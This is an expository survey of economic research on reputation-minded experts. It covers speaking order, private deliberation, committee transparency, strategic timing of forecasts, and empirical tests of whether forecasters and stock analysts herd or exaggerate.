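In the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases, so that their seniors would not overawe them. Ottaviani and Sørensen ask whether this is a good rule for experts who care about their reputations. They measure the strength of an expert who is right with probability *r* as

strength = log[*r*/(1 − *r*)]

An honest report moves the log odds of a rise up or down by the expert's strength. An expert is credible as long as the log odds before the report are no further from zero than that strength.

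The traditional rule that the junior speaks first works well for two experts when the prior is even. Suppose a junior analyst is right 60% of the time and a senior one 70%. If the senior speaks first, the probability moves to 30% or 70%, outside the 40% to 60% range in which the junior reports honestly. If the junior speaks first, it moves only to 40% or 60%, and the senior is still honest.

But when several juniors agree, a better expert who speaks after them may not be credible. In an example from Ottaviani and Sørensen, a rise starts out 50% likely, and four experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. Suppose the best has bad news and the others have good news. All four pieces of news together make a rise 62.5% likely. If the experts speak from weakest to strongest, the first two raise the probability to 75%. The third is then not credible, and the best lowers the probability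 to 37.5%. If the best speaks third instead, the probability is 37.5% when the remaining expert speaks. That expert is credible and raises it back to 62.5%.

A lopsided prior can also reverse the rule. Suppose the prior probability of a rise is 75%, and the junior and senior analysts are right 70% and 80% of the time. If the junior speaks first, the report is worthless, and the investor has only the senior's report, which is right 80% of the time. If the senior speaks first and says "fall", the probability of a rise drops to 43%, and the junior becomes credible when a second opinion could change the decision. The investor is then right 84.5% of the time overall. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, which also studies two experts of unequal ability, concludes that it is generally better for the abler expert to speak first, and that letting the experts decide when to speak is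 better than any fixed order.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that with five or more experts of nearly equal ability, sometimes no speaking order leads to the decision that all the evidence would support. They also show that replacing a committee member with a better one can make decisions worse, because a stronger early speaker may silence someone else. Among committees with the same total strength, the best has a single member. Two analysts who are each right 70% of the time have the same total strength as one who is right 84% of the time. But if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, an investor who hears the two analysts is right only 70% of the time, because when they disagree the investor can only guess.

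All this assumes that experts don't know their own ability. If they do, speaking in turn can help. Take the earlier case in which half of all analysts are right 90% of the time, the others have worthless signals, and each knows which kind they are. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, an investor who gets two separate reports is right 70% of the time, no better than with one. But if the second analyst hears the first, an uninformed second analyst contradicts the first only 27% of the time instead of half the time. Dissent then suggests ability, and an investor who follows the second analyst is right about 75% of the time.

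### Conferring in private

In the opening example, with a prior of 80%, neither separate reports nor a public debate would reveal anything, because even the first analyst would repeat the consensus. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, show that a private conversation can help. In their model, two equally able experts who don't know their own ability tell each other their signals and then send the decision maker a joint message.

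They have no reason to deceive each other, since each cares only about their own reputation and not about outshining the other. If both have bad news, a rise is only 42% likely, even though the prior was 80%. They can then credibly say so. The joint message has only two versions: "we both have bad news" and "we don't both have bad news". Each analyst's reputation depends on the message and the outcome:

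| Joint message | Reputation if the shares rise | Reputation if they fall |
|---|---|---|
| Both have bad news | 0.167 | 0.643 |
| Not both | 0.533 | 0.363 |

The second message is safer because it leaves open which signal each analyst had. When both analysts have bad news, they still expect slightly more from admitting it (0.441) than from hiding it (0.435). If only one has bad news, a rise is still 80% likely, and claiming that both do would give them 0.262 instead of 0.499.

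If *ρ* is the probability that one expert's signal is right, this equilibrium exists when the prior is no higher than

*ρ*²(2 − *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ* + *ρ*²)

which is 80.6% when *ρ* is 0.7. Catonini and colleagues find that separate advice is more informative at priors up to *ρ*, that private discussion is more informative from there to the new limit, and that both are useless beyond it.

| Arrangement | What the investor learns at a prior of 60% | At a prior of 80% |
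|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | Both signals | Nothing |
| Public reports in turn | Both signals if the first report is "fall", otherwise only the first | Nothing |
| Private discussion | Whether both analysts have bad news | Whether both analysts have bad news |

Discussion loses detail at moderate priors because two opposite signals cancel, so both analysts still believe the consensus and want to look as if they had always agreed with it. An investor who only needs to know which outcome is more likely loses nothing, since at these priors only two pieces of bad news would change the answer. But if the prior is 60%, an investor who needs at least a 70% chance of a rise to buy would do so after hearing "not both", even when the signals conflict and the chance is still only 60%.

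Larger groups of experts gain more from discussion. As a group grows, the highest prior at which it can give useful advice approaches 100%, and even a coarse joint message becomes nearly conclusive.

### Asking only when in doubt

A decision maker can also move advisers into the truth-telling range by choosing when to consult them. Suppose the prior probability of a rise is 80%, and the decision maker has her own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. If she asks for advice only when her evidence points against a rise, her advisers can infer from the request that a rise is just 63% likely, and they can answer honestly. With these numbers, the method works at priors from 50% to 84.5%.

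But a boss with good news may also want to ask, in case several advisers all disagree with her. If she always asks, the advisers learn nothing from the request and echo the consensus. Catonini and Stepanov show that the boss's own concern for reputation can solve this. A boss who asks reveals that her evidence contradicts the consensus, which makes her look less able, so a boss whose evidence supports it prefers to decide alone. But too much concern for reputation stops her from asking even when she needs to. Catonini and Stepanov see signs of excessive asking at Nokia, where top managers routinely sought information from middle managers while displaying confidence in the company's strategy, and the middle managers kept their warnings to themselves.

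### Open and closed meetings

In *Secret Sequential Advice*, Bag and Sharma (2016) study what outsiders should see when two experts advise a decision maker in turn. The experts know how accurate their own evidence is, and the second hears the first's advice. In an open meeting, outsiders learn who recommended what and in which order. In a closed one, they learn only the decision and, later, the truth. When each expert can recommend only one of two actions, Bag and Sharma find that closed meetings lead to decisions at least as good as those from open meetings, and sometimes better.

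The known-ability example with an even prior shows why. In a closed meeting, both analysts' reputations rise to 0.56 if the decision proves right and fall to 0.25 if it proves wrong, whatever either of them said. An uninformed second analyst therefore wants the right decision and always supports the first, whose report is right 70% of the time. Only an able second analyst dissents, so the decision maker can follow the dissent. Decisions are then right 80% of the time, as often as if the decision maker knew every signal and both analysts' abilities. In an open meeting, they are right 75% of the time.

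Bag and Sharma find that when experts can say how good their evidence is, or revise their advice after hearing each other, secrecy has a larger advantage and sometimes leads the experts to reveal everything they know.

The opposite conclusion holds in a 2007 model by Visser and Swank, in which outsiders never learn whether the decision was right. A committee carries out a project only if its members agree to, and agreement suggests that they are able. Behind closed doors, members who disagree are tempted to approve a bad project in order to look united. If outsiders can see the disagreement, approving the project no longer hides it. Bag and Sharma point out that in their own model outsiders do learn whether the decision was right, so looking united has no value in itself. Secrecy about who said what is therefore most useful when outsiders can eventually check the decision.

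### Two committee experiments

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested the effects of openness in a laboratory. Two-person committees voted on whether to change the status quo, and a change required both votes. Members knew their own ability. High-ability members knew the right choice, while low-ability members had evidence that might be wrong. Members took a straw poll, discussed the quality of their evidence in an open chat, and then voted. Other participants, the principals, then judged each member's ability, and the members' pay depended on these judgments.

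Principals saw only the decision in one treatment, the decision and the votes in a second, and the votes and the whole discussion in a third. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee used the second arrangement before 1993, publishing votes but not transcripts.

The theory predicts that members share everything when the discussion is private. When principals can read it, nobody admits to weak evidence, and members stick to their first opinion even if they no longer believe it, because changing it would reveal low ability. If half of all members are able and the others are right 70% of the time, the formulas in the paper give these error rates:

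| What principals see | Errors when the status quo is right | Errors when change is right |
|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Votes and discussion | 2.25% | 27.75% |

These percentages illustrate the theory and are not experimental results. In this example, full openness doubles the average error rate. A principal who mainly fears changing the status quo by mistake might still prefer full openness, because members who refuse to change their minds seldom agree to a change.

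In the laboratory, committees did make more mistakes under full openness than under secrecy. High-ability members voted in line with their evidence 98.2% of the time, and always in the last five rounds. Participants revealed more in the public chat than the theory predicts, perhaps because some dislike lying, but still less than in private. In the intermediate treatment, which published only the votes, error rates were close to those under full openness. The theory had predicted no harm from this treatment, since members could still talk freely and then vote together.

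Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the Visser and Swank model. Half the participants formed two-person committees that could approve or reject a risky project, and the other half evaluated the members' ability without being told whether the decision was right. Across four treatments, members were paid either only for the project's result or also for the evaluators' opinion of them, and evaluators saw either only the decision or also the members' statements about how confident they were in it.

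Able members always received correct signals, while other members' signals were right only half the time, so if two members' signals conflicted, at least one of them was not able. If half of all members are able and committees approve projects only after two good signals, approval should raise a member's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60, and rejection should lower it to 0.45. In all four treatments, evaluators thought better of committees that approved projects. But contrary to the theory, committees with a reputation at stake approved projects on conflicting signals no more often than other committees.

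The theory also implies that evaluators should ignore statements from members who want to impress them, since anyone can claim to be confident. But about half of these members made statements that depended on their evidence, and evaluators rated more confident committees higher. Across the treatments, evaluators' ratings were considerably more informative about ability when they could read statements. Members first talked in private in every treatment, so this finding is consistent with Fehrler and Hughes's result. It suggests that a committee can explain its decision in public without holding its whole discussion in public.

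### Hiding agreement and hiding leanings

An organizer can withhold particular facts instead of closing the whole meeting. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) considers two forecasters, Alice and Bob, who each know their own ability. Each makes a forecast, receives new evidence and may then revise. A platform decides whether Bob sees Alice's first forecast before he revises his own. The decision maker sees both forecasters' first and final forecasts and any feedback Bob received, and everyone later learns the truth.

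A forecaster may be reluctant to revise if more able forecasters change their minds less often, and hearing that a colleague agrees makes it easier to ignore new evidence. Lukyanov gives conditions under which the most accurate policy shows Bob some of Alice's agreements and none of her disagreements, so when Bob hears nothing, he has some reason to think she disagreed.

For example, suppose Bob first forecast a rise, and new evidence has brought him back to even odds. Alice's first forecasts are right 70% of the time, and when hers matches Bob's, the platform tells him so half the time. Bob then hears nothing 65% of the time if the shares are going to rise and 85% of the time if they are going to fall, so hearing nothing lowers his probability of a rise to 43%. The best policy reveals just enough agreement that the less able forecaster follows the new evidence when he hears nothing. Revealing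 more would only give more forecasters a reason to stick to their first forecasts.

The gain is small. In one of Lukyanov's examples, the best policy leads to about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing Bob every forecast. It can also be the wrong policy when some mistakes are more harmful than others. If missing a danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, complete secrecy between the forecasters can do better. If the forecasters would ignore their evidence from the start, no feedback rule would help.

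In the panels that Lukyanov and Salakhov study, the audience always sees which expert made each report. Depending on the policy, it also learns every expert's leaning, only how many lean each way, or nothing about leanings. If 60 of 100 experts lean towards "safe" but only 57 say "safe", an audience that knows the count can tell that, on balance, three experts abandoned that side because of their evidence. An audience that knew nothing about leanings could not tell those three from experts who leaned towards "unsafe" all along. Lukyanov and Salakhov show that as the panel grows, revealing the count can keep a handful of honest reports informative, while the same handful becomes uninformative if the audience learns nothing about leanings.

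### Advice that keeps the truth hidden

An analyst who talks an investor out of funding a start-up may never be proved wrong, because nobody finds out how the company would have done. Similarly, a referee who rejects a paper may keep it obscure. In *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019), the more the audience believes in success after hearing the advice, the more it later learns about the truth. Other models, such as Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's, treat the chance of learning the truth as fixed.

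Suppose a start-up has a 40% chance of success, and an analyst with the usual 70% accuracy receives good news, which raises the chance to 61%. If the truth always came out, the analyst would report the good news. Now suppose it comes out only if the investor goes ahead. If the investor expects honesty, recommending the investment gives the analyst an expected reputation of 0.457. Advising against it guarantees a reputation of 0.537, because the investor never learns the truth and an able analyst is more likely than a less able one to have seen bad news. The analyst therefore advises against an investment that will probably succeed.

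This temptation disappears above a prior of 50%, because unchecked bad news then looks like a sign of low ability. Honesty is therefore possible only at priors from 50% to 70%, instead of 30% to 70%. Unpromising start-ups lose the benefit of favourable evidence, while promising ones are no worse off. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry for new products, and suggest that competing experts or consumer reviews could lower it by giving the audience other evidence.

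A better reputation can make an analyst's advice less credible. Suppose that investors will run a small trial, which reveals the truth, only if they think success is more than 20% likely after hearing the advice. At a prior of 40%, an average analyst's negative advice lowers the probability to 22%, so the trial goes ahead and the analyst has reason to be honest. An analyst with a reputation of 0.80 lowers it to 13%, which prevents the trial. This analyst can avoid being checked, and so can't credibly report even good news. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect". When the truth always comes out, a better reputation instead widens the truth-telling range.

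### Choosing when to predict

Forecasters often choose when to speak as well as what to say. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) studies a single analyst who can make one prediction before an event. The analyst is either an expert, who may learn the outcome at some point beforehand, or a quack, who never learns anything. The analyst knows which they are, and benefits from a good reputation both before and after the event.

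Consider two periods and two equally likely outcomes. Half of all analysts are experts. They have an even chance of learning the outcome in the first period and, failing that, an even chance in the second, and they predict as soon as they know. If an analyst's payoff in each period is the square of the odds that they are an expert, quacks make their guesses at rates that lead to these reputations:

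| Analyst's choice | Reputation before the event | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict in the first period | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Predict in the second period | 0.51, then 0.47 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Never predict | 0.51, then 0.56 | – | – |

Early predictions must earn more credit than later ones when they prove right, or experts would wait. Because quacks predict more often than experts do, making any prediction lowers an analyst's reputation at first, and staying silent raises it. A quack makes a prediction only for the chance of a large reward if it turns out right.

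Smirnov and Starkov note that early earnings forecasts tend to be more informative. Other researchers have attributed this to later analysts copying earlier ones to share the blame, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but in Smirnov and Starkov's model it happens with only one analyst. The result requires the very best reputations to be disproportionately valuable, as they might be for star analysts who attract consulting contracts or clients' money. Otherwise quacks would rather stay silent than gamble, and predictions can't be spread over time in this way. Apart from some special cases, all predictions then arrive on a single date in equilibrium.

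## What forecast records and experiments show

If early earnings forecasts are more informative than later ones, an economist can't tell whether later analysts copied earlier ones to share the blame if they were wrong, or whether each analyst chose when to issue a forecast. Most attempts to test theories of reputation face a similar problem.

The theories concern the difference between what experts say and what they believe, but researchers usually know only what experts said. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2%, a forecaster publishes 3%, and the forecaster's private evidence deserves the same weight as the consensus. The forecast is honest if that evidence pointed to 4%, exaggerated if it pointed to 3%, and timid if it pointed to 6%, but no survey records the evidence. Researchers also have to assume that forecasters mean their published figures as best estimates, because in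 cheap-talk models the same information can be expressed in any wording.

Honest forecasters can cluster without herding, either because they have almost no private evidence and all stay near the consensus, or because they have excellent evidence and all land near the outcome. Forecasters with identical beliefs may spread out to win publicity, so a wide spread doesn't prove independence either.

### Comparing errors with distance from the consensus

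Ottaviani and Sørensen propose using the outcome to make up for the missing evidence. An honest forecast already makes the best use of what the forecaster knows, so nobody should be able to predict its error from its distance from the consensus. A researcher can check this with the regression

outcome − forecast = *a* + *b* × (forecast − consensus) + chance error

If *b* is positive, growth tends to turn out farther from the consensus than forecast, which suggests that forecasters hold back. If *b* is negative, they tend to overshoot. For a forecaster whose evidence points to 4% and deserves the same weight as the 2% consensus, the theories predict the following:

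| Forecaster's behaviour | Published forecast | Average growth after such a forecast | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.00% | 3.00% | 0 |
| Shades the forecast for a trusting audience | 2.50% | 3.00% | 1 |
| Sends one of two messages in the reputational equilibrium | 2.56% | 2.56% | 0 |
| Competes for a prize for the closest forecast | 3.24% | 3.00% | −0.19 |

Forecasters who know their own ability and want to impress a trusting audience also produce a negative *b*, so a researcher can't tell from a negative estimate whether forecasters want a prize or a reputation. An estimate of zero is also ambiguous, because it fits both complete honesty and the vague but unbiased advice that Ottaviani and Sørensen predict. To detect vagueness, a researcher would have to know how much information the forecasters left out.

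The regression has to use the consensus that forecasters knew when they made their forecasts. If a researcher instead uses the average of the new forecasts, honest forecasters will appear to exaggerate heavily. In a large group of honest forecasters, private errors cancel out in the average, so each forecast differs from it only by that forecaster's own error. The difference between the forecast and the outcome includes the same error in full, which makes the estimate of *b* −1.

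### Forecasters of the economy

Laster and colleagues tested their theory that some employers pay forecasters for publicity as well as accuracy. Their data came from the December issues of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that publishes named firms' forecasts of US economic growth for the coming year. Between 1976 and 1995, 129 firms contributed 1,197 forecasts. Industrial corporations use forecasts mainly for their own planning, so Laster and colleagues expected them to care most about accuracy. They expected independent forecasters, who have to attract clients, to care most about publicity.

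Industrial corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and independent forecasters' by 0.82. Banks, econometric modellers and securities firms fell in between. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it, so independent forecasters were not simply more optimistic or pessimistic than the rest.

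They also made the largest errors. Of 38 firms that contributed regularly, only one was more accurate than the consensus over the whole period, and the typical error of the consensus was 22% smaller than the average firm's. A firm that wanted only to be accurate could have done well by copying the previous month's consensus, which was usually very similar to the current one.

These results support the view that competition for publicity makes forecasters contradict the consensus. But people with unusual views or methods may be more likely to set up their own firms, which would produce the same pattern without any exaggeration. Laster and colleagues discuss another possibility, which they call the "Rolodex hypothesis". Journalists looking for a range of opinions may call a forecaster who is always gloomy or always cheerful, whether or not the forecasts prove right. Researchers could look for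 these contrarian types by checking whether the same firms are always on the same side of the consensus.

In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate predictions as they became older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, he used two decades of *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts, in which dozens of economists predicted unemployment, output and other figures. Laster and colleagues report that he also found that unconventional forecasts were more common at firms named after the forecaster.

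The effect of age fits Avery and Chevalier's theory if forecasters learn about their own ability as they gain experience. But outdated methods or overconfidence could also explain why forecasters become bolder and less accurate as they age.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got contradictory results. It suggests that a difference in the two surveys' methods may explain the conflict. One difference is that *Business Week* named its forecasters, while the Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts anonymously. Forecasters can't build a public reputation from anonymous forecasts, so if anonymity explains the conflict, it strengthens the case that Lamont's forecasters were acting strategically.

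Laster and colleagues also describe a study by Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), who applied a test much like the regression above to forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. For every 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) by which a forecast exceeded the previous month's consensus, it overshot the outcome by a further 5.6 to 7.9 basis points. That corresponds to a *b* of about −0.56 to −0.79, much steeper than the −0.19 in the contest example. The contest model can produce such slopes only if forecasters' private evidence is about a sixth to a twenty-fifth as precise as the public information.

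Ehrbeck and Waldmann doubted that strategy could explain their result. Forecasters who strayed from the consensus made larger errors and also behaved like less able forecasters, so they seemed to be damaging their reputations in both ways. Ehrbeck and Waldmann preferred a psychological explanation, that forecasters were overconfident and gave the consensus too little weight. Laster and colleagues reply that straying makes sense if the rewards go to whoever happens to be right. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, because a forecaster who sincerely trusts weak evidence can publish the same number as one who exaggerates it on purpose.

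### Careers and boldness among analysts

Stock analysts make many more forecasts than economists do, and researchers can follow their careers. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate earnings forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, which fits these incentives.

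This is some of the most direct evidence for the conformity view, because it covers both the conformity and the penalty for boldness. It doesn't show why employers punish boldness. They may think a lone mistake reveals low ability, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model, or they may see signs of poor judgment that the researchers' measure of accuracy misses.

Clement and Tse (2005) classified an analyst's revised forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst had forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and the consensus was $1.10, a new forecast of $1.20 would be bold and one of $1.05 would be herding. They found that analysts with more experience and better past accuracy were more likely to be bold, and that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones.

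Clement and Tse measured boldness partly by how an analyst's forecast changed, and analysts often change their forecasts because they have learned something. This may be why their finding seems to contradict Lamont's, that radical forecasters were less accurate. Clement and Tse's finding suggests that able analysts are freer to use their own information. It doesn't prove that the others suppressed theirs, because an analyst who is catching up with public news will also move towards the consensus.

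*Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games* (Yoon, 2007) lists both studies, along with Lamont's, among those that found herding. But Lamont mainly found that established forecasters are radical, so his study counts as evidence of herding only if one looks only at the young ones. Differences in boldness between two groups also don't show which group, if either, is honest.

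### The Bernhardt test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test that asks whether analysts overshoot or undershoot, without requiring a measure of their private evidence. It has four steps:

1. For each earnings forecast, find the consensus at the time the analyst made it.
2. Among forecasts above the consensus, calculate the share that turned out higher than actual earnings.
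3. Among forecasts below the consensus, calculate the share that turned out lower than actual earnings.
4. Average the two shares to get a statistic, *S*.

An analyst who reports a true middle estimate, with earnings equally likely to fall on either side, will overshoot half the time whatever the evidence, so *S* should be 0.5. *S* will be below 0.5 for an analyst who shades forecasts towards the consensus, and so overshoots less often, and above 0.5 for one who exaggerates.

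Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect a whole industry. Suppose an unexpected boom raises every company's earnings. Of 100 honest forecasts above the consensus, perhaps only 35 will prove too high, while 65 of 100 below it will prove too low, so the average is still 50%. Averaging gives the same protection if the researcher's measure of earnings is consistently higher than the one analysts were trying to predict. Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to allow for analysts who share information and for news that arrives between forecasts.

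In the growth example with equally precise private and public information, *S* would be 0.35 for forecasters who shaded their forecasts for a trusting audience and 0.57 for contestants. In the equilibrium with two messages, it would be about 0.51, too close to the value for honest forecasts for most researchers to notice the difference. Like the regression, the test can detect slanted forecasts but not vague ones.

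Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, rather than herding toward it. The bias was smaller when analysts had more information, just as forecasters in the contest model exaggerate less when their evidence is better. Zitzewitz (2001) also found that stock analysts exaggerated their differences with the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that he proposed a model in which the market judges analysts with a simple statistical technique instead of full Bayesian reasoning. Such a market may not fully correct for exaggeration, so concern for reputation could keep forecasts slanted even without a prize.

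These two studies are strong evidence against the idea that analysts generally shift their earnings forecasts towards the consensus. They are consistent with the career evidence, since young analysts may exaggerate less than older ones without herding in the strict sense. The studies don't show whether analysts exaggerate to win prizes, to look able or because they overrate their own evidence.

### Recommendations and mergers

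By contrast, the evidence on stock recommendations, such as "buy" or "sell", suggests that analysts herd. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They conclude that investors know analysts tend to herd and treat agreement as less informative. Analysts at larger brokerages were more likely to herd, as were those covering stocks on which recommendations differed little.

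Analysts may conform more in recommendations than in earnings forecasts because recommendations are harder to check. A company eventually publishes its earnings, but there is no agreed date for judging whether a "buy" was right. The price reactions also have a simpler explanation. Even an honest analyst's recommendation may repeat information investors have already heard from other analysts when it joins the consensus.

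*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* used mergers between brokerages, which reduce the number of analysts covering a company. In the study's theory, having more analysts brings forecasts closer together if analysts want to match one another, and spreads them out if analysts want to differ. Changes in the spread after mergers supported herding. The method doesn't require researchers to know any analyst's evidence, but a merger can also change which analysts remain and how much they know, and either could affect the spread. The result conflicts with that of Bernhardt and colleagues, who also studied earnings forecasts.

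### Noise, old information and overreaction

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, showed that common tests can indicate herding even among forecasters who pay no attention to one another. He defines "noise" as any part of a forecast that doesn't make it more accurate. Noise may come from carelessness, a poor model, a fixed view about long-run growth, or a choice to publish high inflation forecasts because an underestimate would be especially harmful.

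Random errors in forecasts can look like herding in one test and anti-herding in another. Suppose all forecasters know that growth will probably be 2%, but each adds a new, independent error every month. If Alice forecasts 2.6% in November, her December forecast will on average be back at 2%. A researcher who looks at revisions will see her move towards the consensus and conclude that she herds. Growth will also be 2% on average, so a researcher who compares forecasts with actual growth will see that she overshot and conclude that she anti-herds.

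In Clements's model, the relationship between a forecast and its error is

cov(outcome − forecast, forecast) = −(variance of the noise)

If forecasts differ only because forecasters have different private information, and they use it well, *b* is zero. In the growth example, adding noise with a quarter of the variance of the honest forecasts makes *b* −0.20 and *S* about 0.56. Competition for a prize gave almost the same figures, −0.19 and 0.57.

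Old information causes a different problem, because any forecasters who update only occasionally will move towards the latest consensus when they catch up on the news it contains. This makes their forecasts more accurate, whereas herding would make them less accurate.

Clements applied the tests to forecasts of US inflation and output growth from 1981 to 2013 and found little evidence of either herding or anti-herding. Forecasters seemed to disagree mainly because of noise, or because they had private information and couldn't observe the economy's past exactly. But the forecasts came from the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters, where Lamont's result also did not appear, and forecasters who publish under their own names may behave differently.

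*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, by Allayioti and Garratt, provides more recent evidence from forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, made one, three, six and twelve months ahead. The data run to December 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. Most of the forecasters work for investment banks.

When Allayioti and Garratt used the current consensus, their tests based on revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases, but this comparison is unreliable because news that changes one forecaster's prediction usually changes the current consensus too. When they used the previous consensus instead, only 44% of cases gave a significant result. Tests based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51% of cases, and most of the remaining results pointed to anti-herding. The Bernhardt test also pointed more often to anti-herding than to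 herding.

Allayioti and Garratt then tested for overreaction. If people respond too strongly to news, a large upward revision will tend to be followed by an outcome below the new forecast. They found a significant relationship between revisions and forecast errors for one currency at a horizon of one month, five at three months and all nine at six months, and most of the estimates indicated overreaction. The results changed little when they accounted for economic uncertainty, market volatility and other known influences on exchange rates.

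At horizons of one and three months, more than 95% of individual forecasters in this market made larger errors than someone who always predicted no change, so noise or overreaction seems more likely than skilled use of private evidence. Overreaction can produce the same errors as exaggeration for the sake of reputation, although a forecaster who overreacts believes the published number and one who exaggerates believes something more moderate. These results therefore count against widespread herding, but they give only weak support to the theory that reputation makes experts contradict the consensus.

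To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same forecasters for a public forecast and a private one, and pay them for the accuracy of the private one. Overreaction should appear in both forecasts, but an attempt to impress people should appear only in the public one.

### Analysts who win awards

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* avoids some of these problems by studying a sudden change in reputation. It compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, the award explains any difference between their changes. Overall, the results supported the theory's predictions that people with a high reputation herd less and that herding is more likely when experts' information is highly correlated.

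Yoon's model suggests the opposite, that forecasters with a good reputation should be more likely to copy others. In the model, one forecaster hears another's prediction before speaking, and both have equally good evidence. A forecaster gets a special reward for being the only one who is right and a special penalty for being the only one who is wrong. If their evidence conflicts, each is equally likely to be right, so the second forecaster copies the first whenever the penalty is larger than the reward. Yoon argues that people with a good reputation have more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a success.

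Lukyanov and Vlasova's theory of caution may still hold for doctors or consultants whose safe advice prevents anyone from learning the truth. But companies publish their earnings whatever analysts say, and in that setting the award study fits the two-signal model, in which a better reputation makes experts bolder.

The study can't easily show why winners become bolder. The award may strengthen their confidence in their own evidence or protect them from the consequences of mistakes, as the model assumes. It may also give them better access to company managers, and analysts with better evidence should depart from the consensus more often even if they don't care about reputation.

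### A laboratory test

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the evidence that experts receive and see how the experts use it. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the simplest reputational model, with one expert and one evaluator. Most earlier experiments with reputation-minded experts had involved committees.

The experiment used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core. The core's colour, blue or orange, was the state, and the shell's colour was the expert's signal. A computer drew each ball from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, shell and core always matched. In the uninformative urn, half the shells were blue and half orange, whatever the colour of the core. The expert, called the reporter, saw only the shell and didn't know which urn the ball came from.

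The reporter sent a message, "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the message and the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when their estimates were accurate.

To keep the game simple, Meloso and colleagues made reporters say "blue" after a blue shell. Reporters could lie only after an orange shell, and they decided before seeing the shell whether they would. Blue cores made up 60% of the total in one treatment and 80% in the other, so lying meant agreeing with the consensus.

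The signal was right 75% of the time on average, so an evaluator who trusts the reporter will get honest reports when the prior probability of a blue core is at most 75%. At a prior of 60%, an orange shell makes an orange core 67% likely, and the reporter does better by being honest. At 80%, a blue core is still 57% likely after an orange shell, so the reporter does better by lying and saying "blue". But even at 60%, another equilibrium has reporters always saying "blue" and evaluators giving the message little weight. Honesty is the better choice at that prior only if evaluators think reporters are honest more than 57% of the time.

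Ninety-four people took part, each playing 64 rounds with changing partners. Once they had some experience, reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time at a prior of 60% and 37% of the time at a prior of 80%. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but reporters often lied even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. If every reporter had been honest at the 80% prior, hearing "blue" would have raised the probability of a blue core to 92%. Given how often reporters lied, the probability should have risen to only about 83%.

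Individual reporters varied widely around these averages. About 41% lied most of the time at both priors, and 30% were mostly honest at both. Only 15% were mostly honest at the 60% prior and mostly dishonest at the 80% prior, as a reporter facing a trusting evaluator should be. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently honest group may have disliked lying.

Evaluators understood part of the game. They gave the best ratings to reporters who correctly said "orange" and the worst to those who wrongly said it. The table compares their average estimates with those of an evaluator who knew how often reporters lied and applied Bayes' rule correctly:

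| Message and core | Average estimate, 60% prior | Correct estimate, 60% prior | Average estimate, 80% prior | Correct estimate, 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue", blue core | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", orange core | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| "Orange", orange core | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| "Orange", blue core | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Evaluators made their largest mistake about the message "blue" when the prior chance of a blue core was 80%. Reporters lied more often there than at the 60% prior, so a wrong "blue" should have counted less against their ability, but evaluators punished it more. Their ratings implied a median belief that 65% of reporters were honest at the 80% prior and 50% at the 60% prior. Meloso and colleagues suggest that evaluators may have mistaken accuracy for honesty. When most cores are blue, "blue" is usually right even if the reporter is lying.

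This harshness made lying less attractive than it would have been with a fully rational evaluator, but at the 80% prior, a reporter with an orange shell could still expect an estimate about 10 percentage points higher by lying. At the 60% prior, honesty was better, but only by about 2 points.

Meloso and colleagues also had reporters play against computers, to test whether uncertainty about the evaluator explained the lying. When the computer was programmed to assume the reporter was honest, honesty at the 60% prior rose from 49% to about 66%, while behaviour at the 80% prior hardly changed. Other computers started with no strong assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. Reporters behaved with these much as they did with people. Early on, they lied 46% of the time at the 60% prior, which gave the computers little evidence that reporters were honest.

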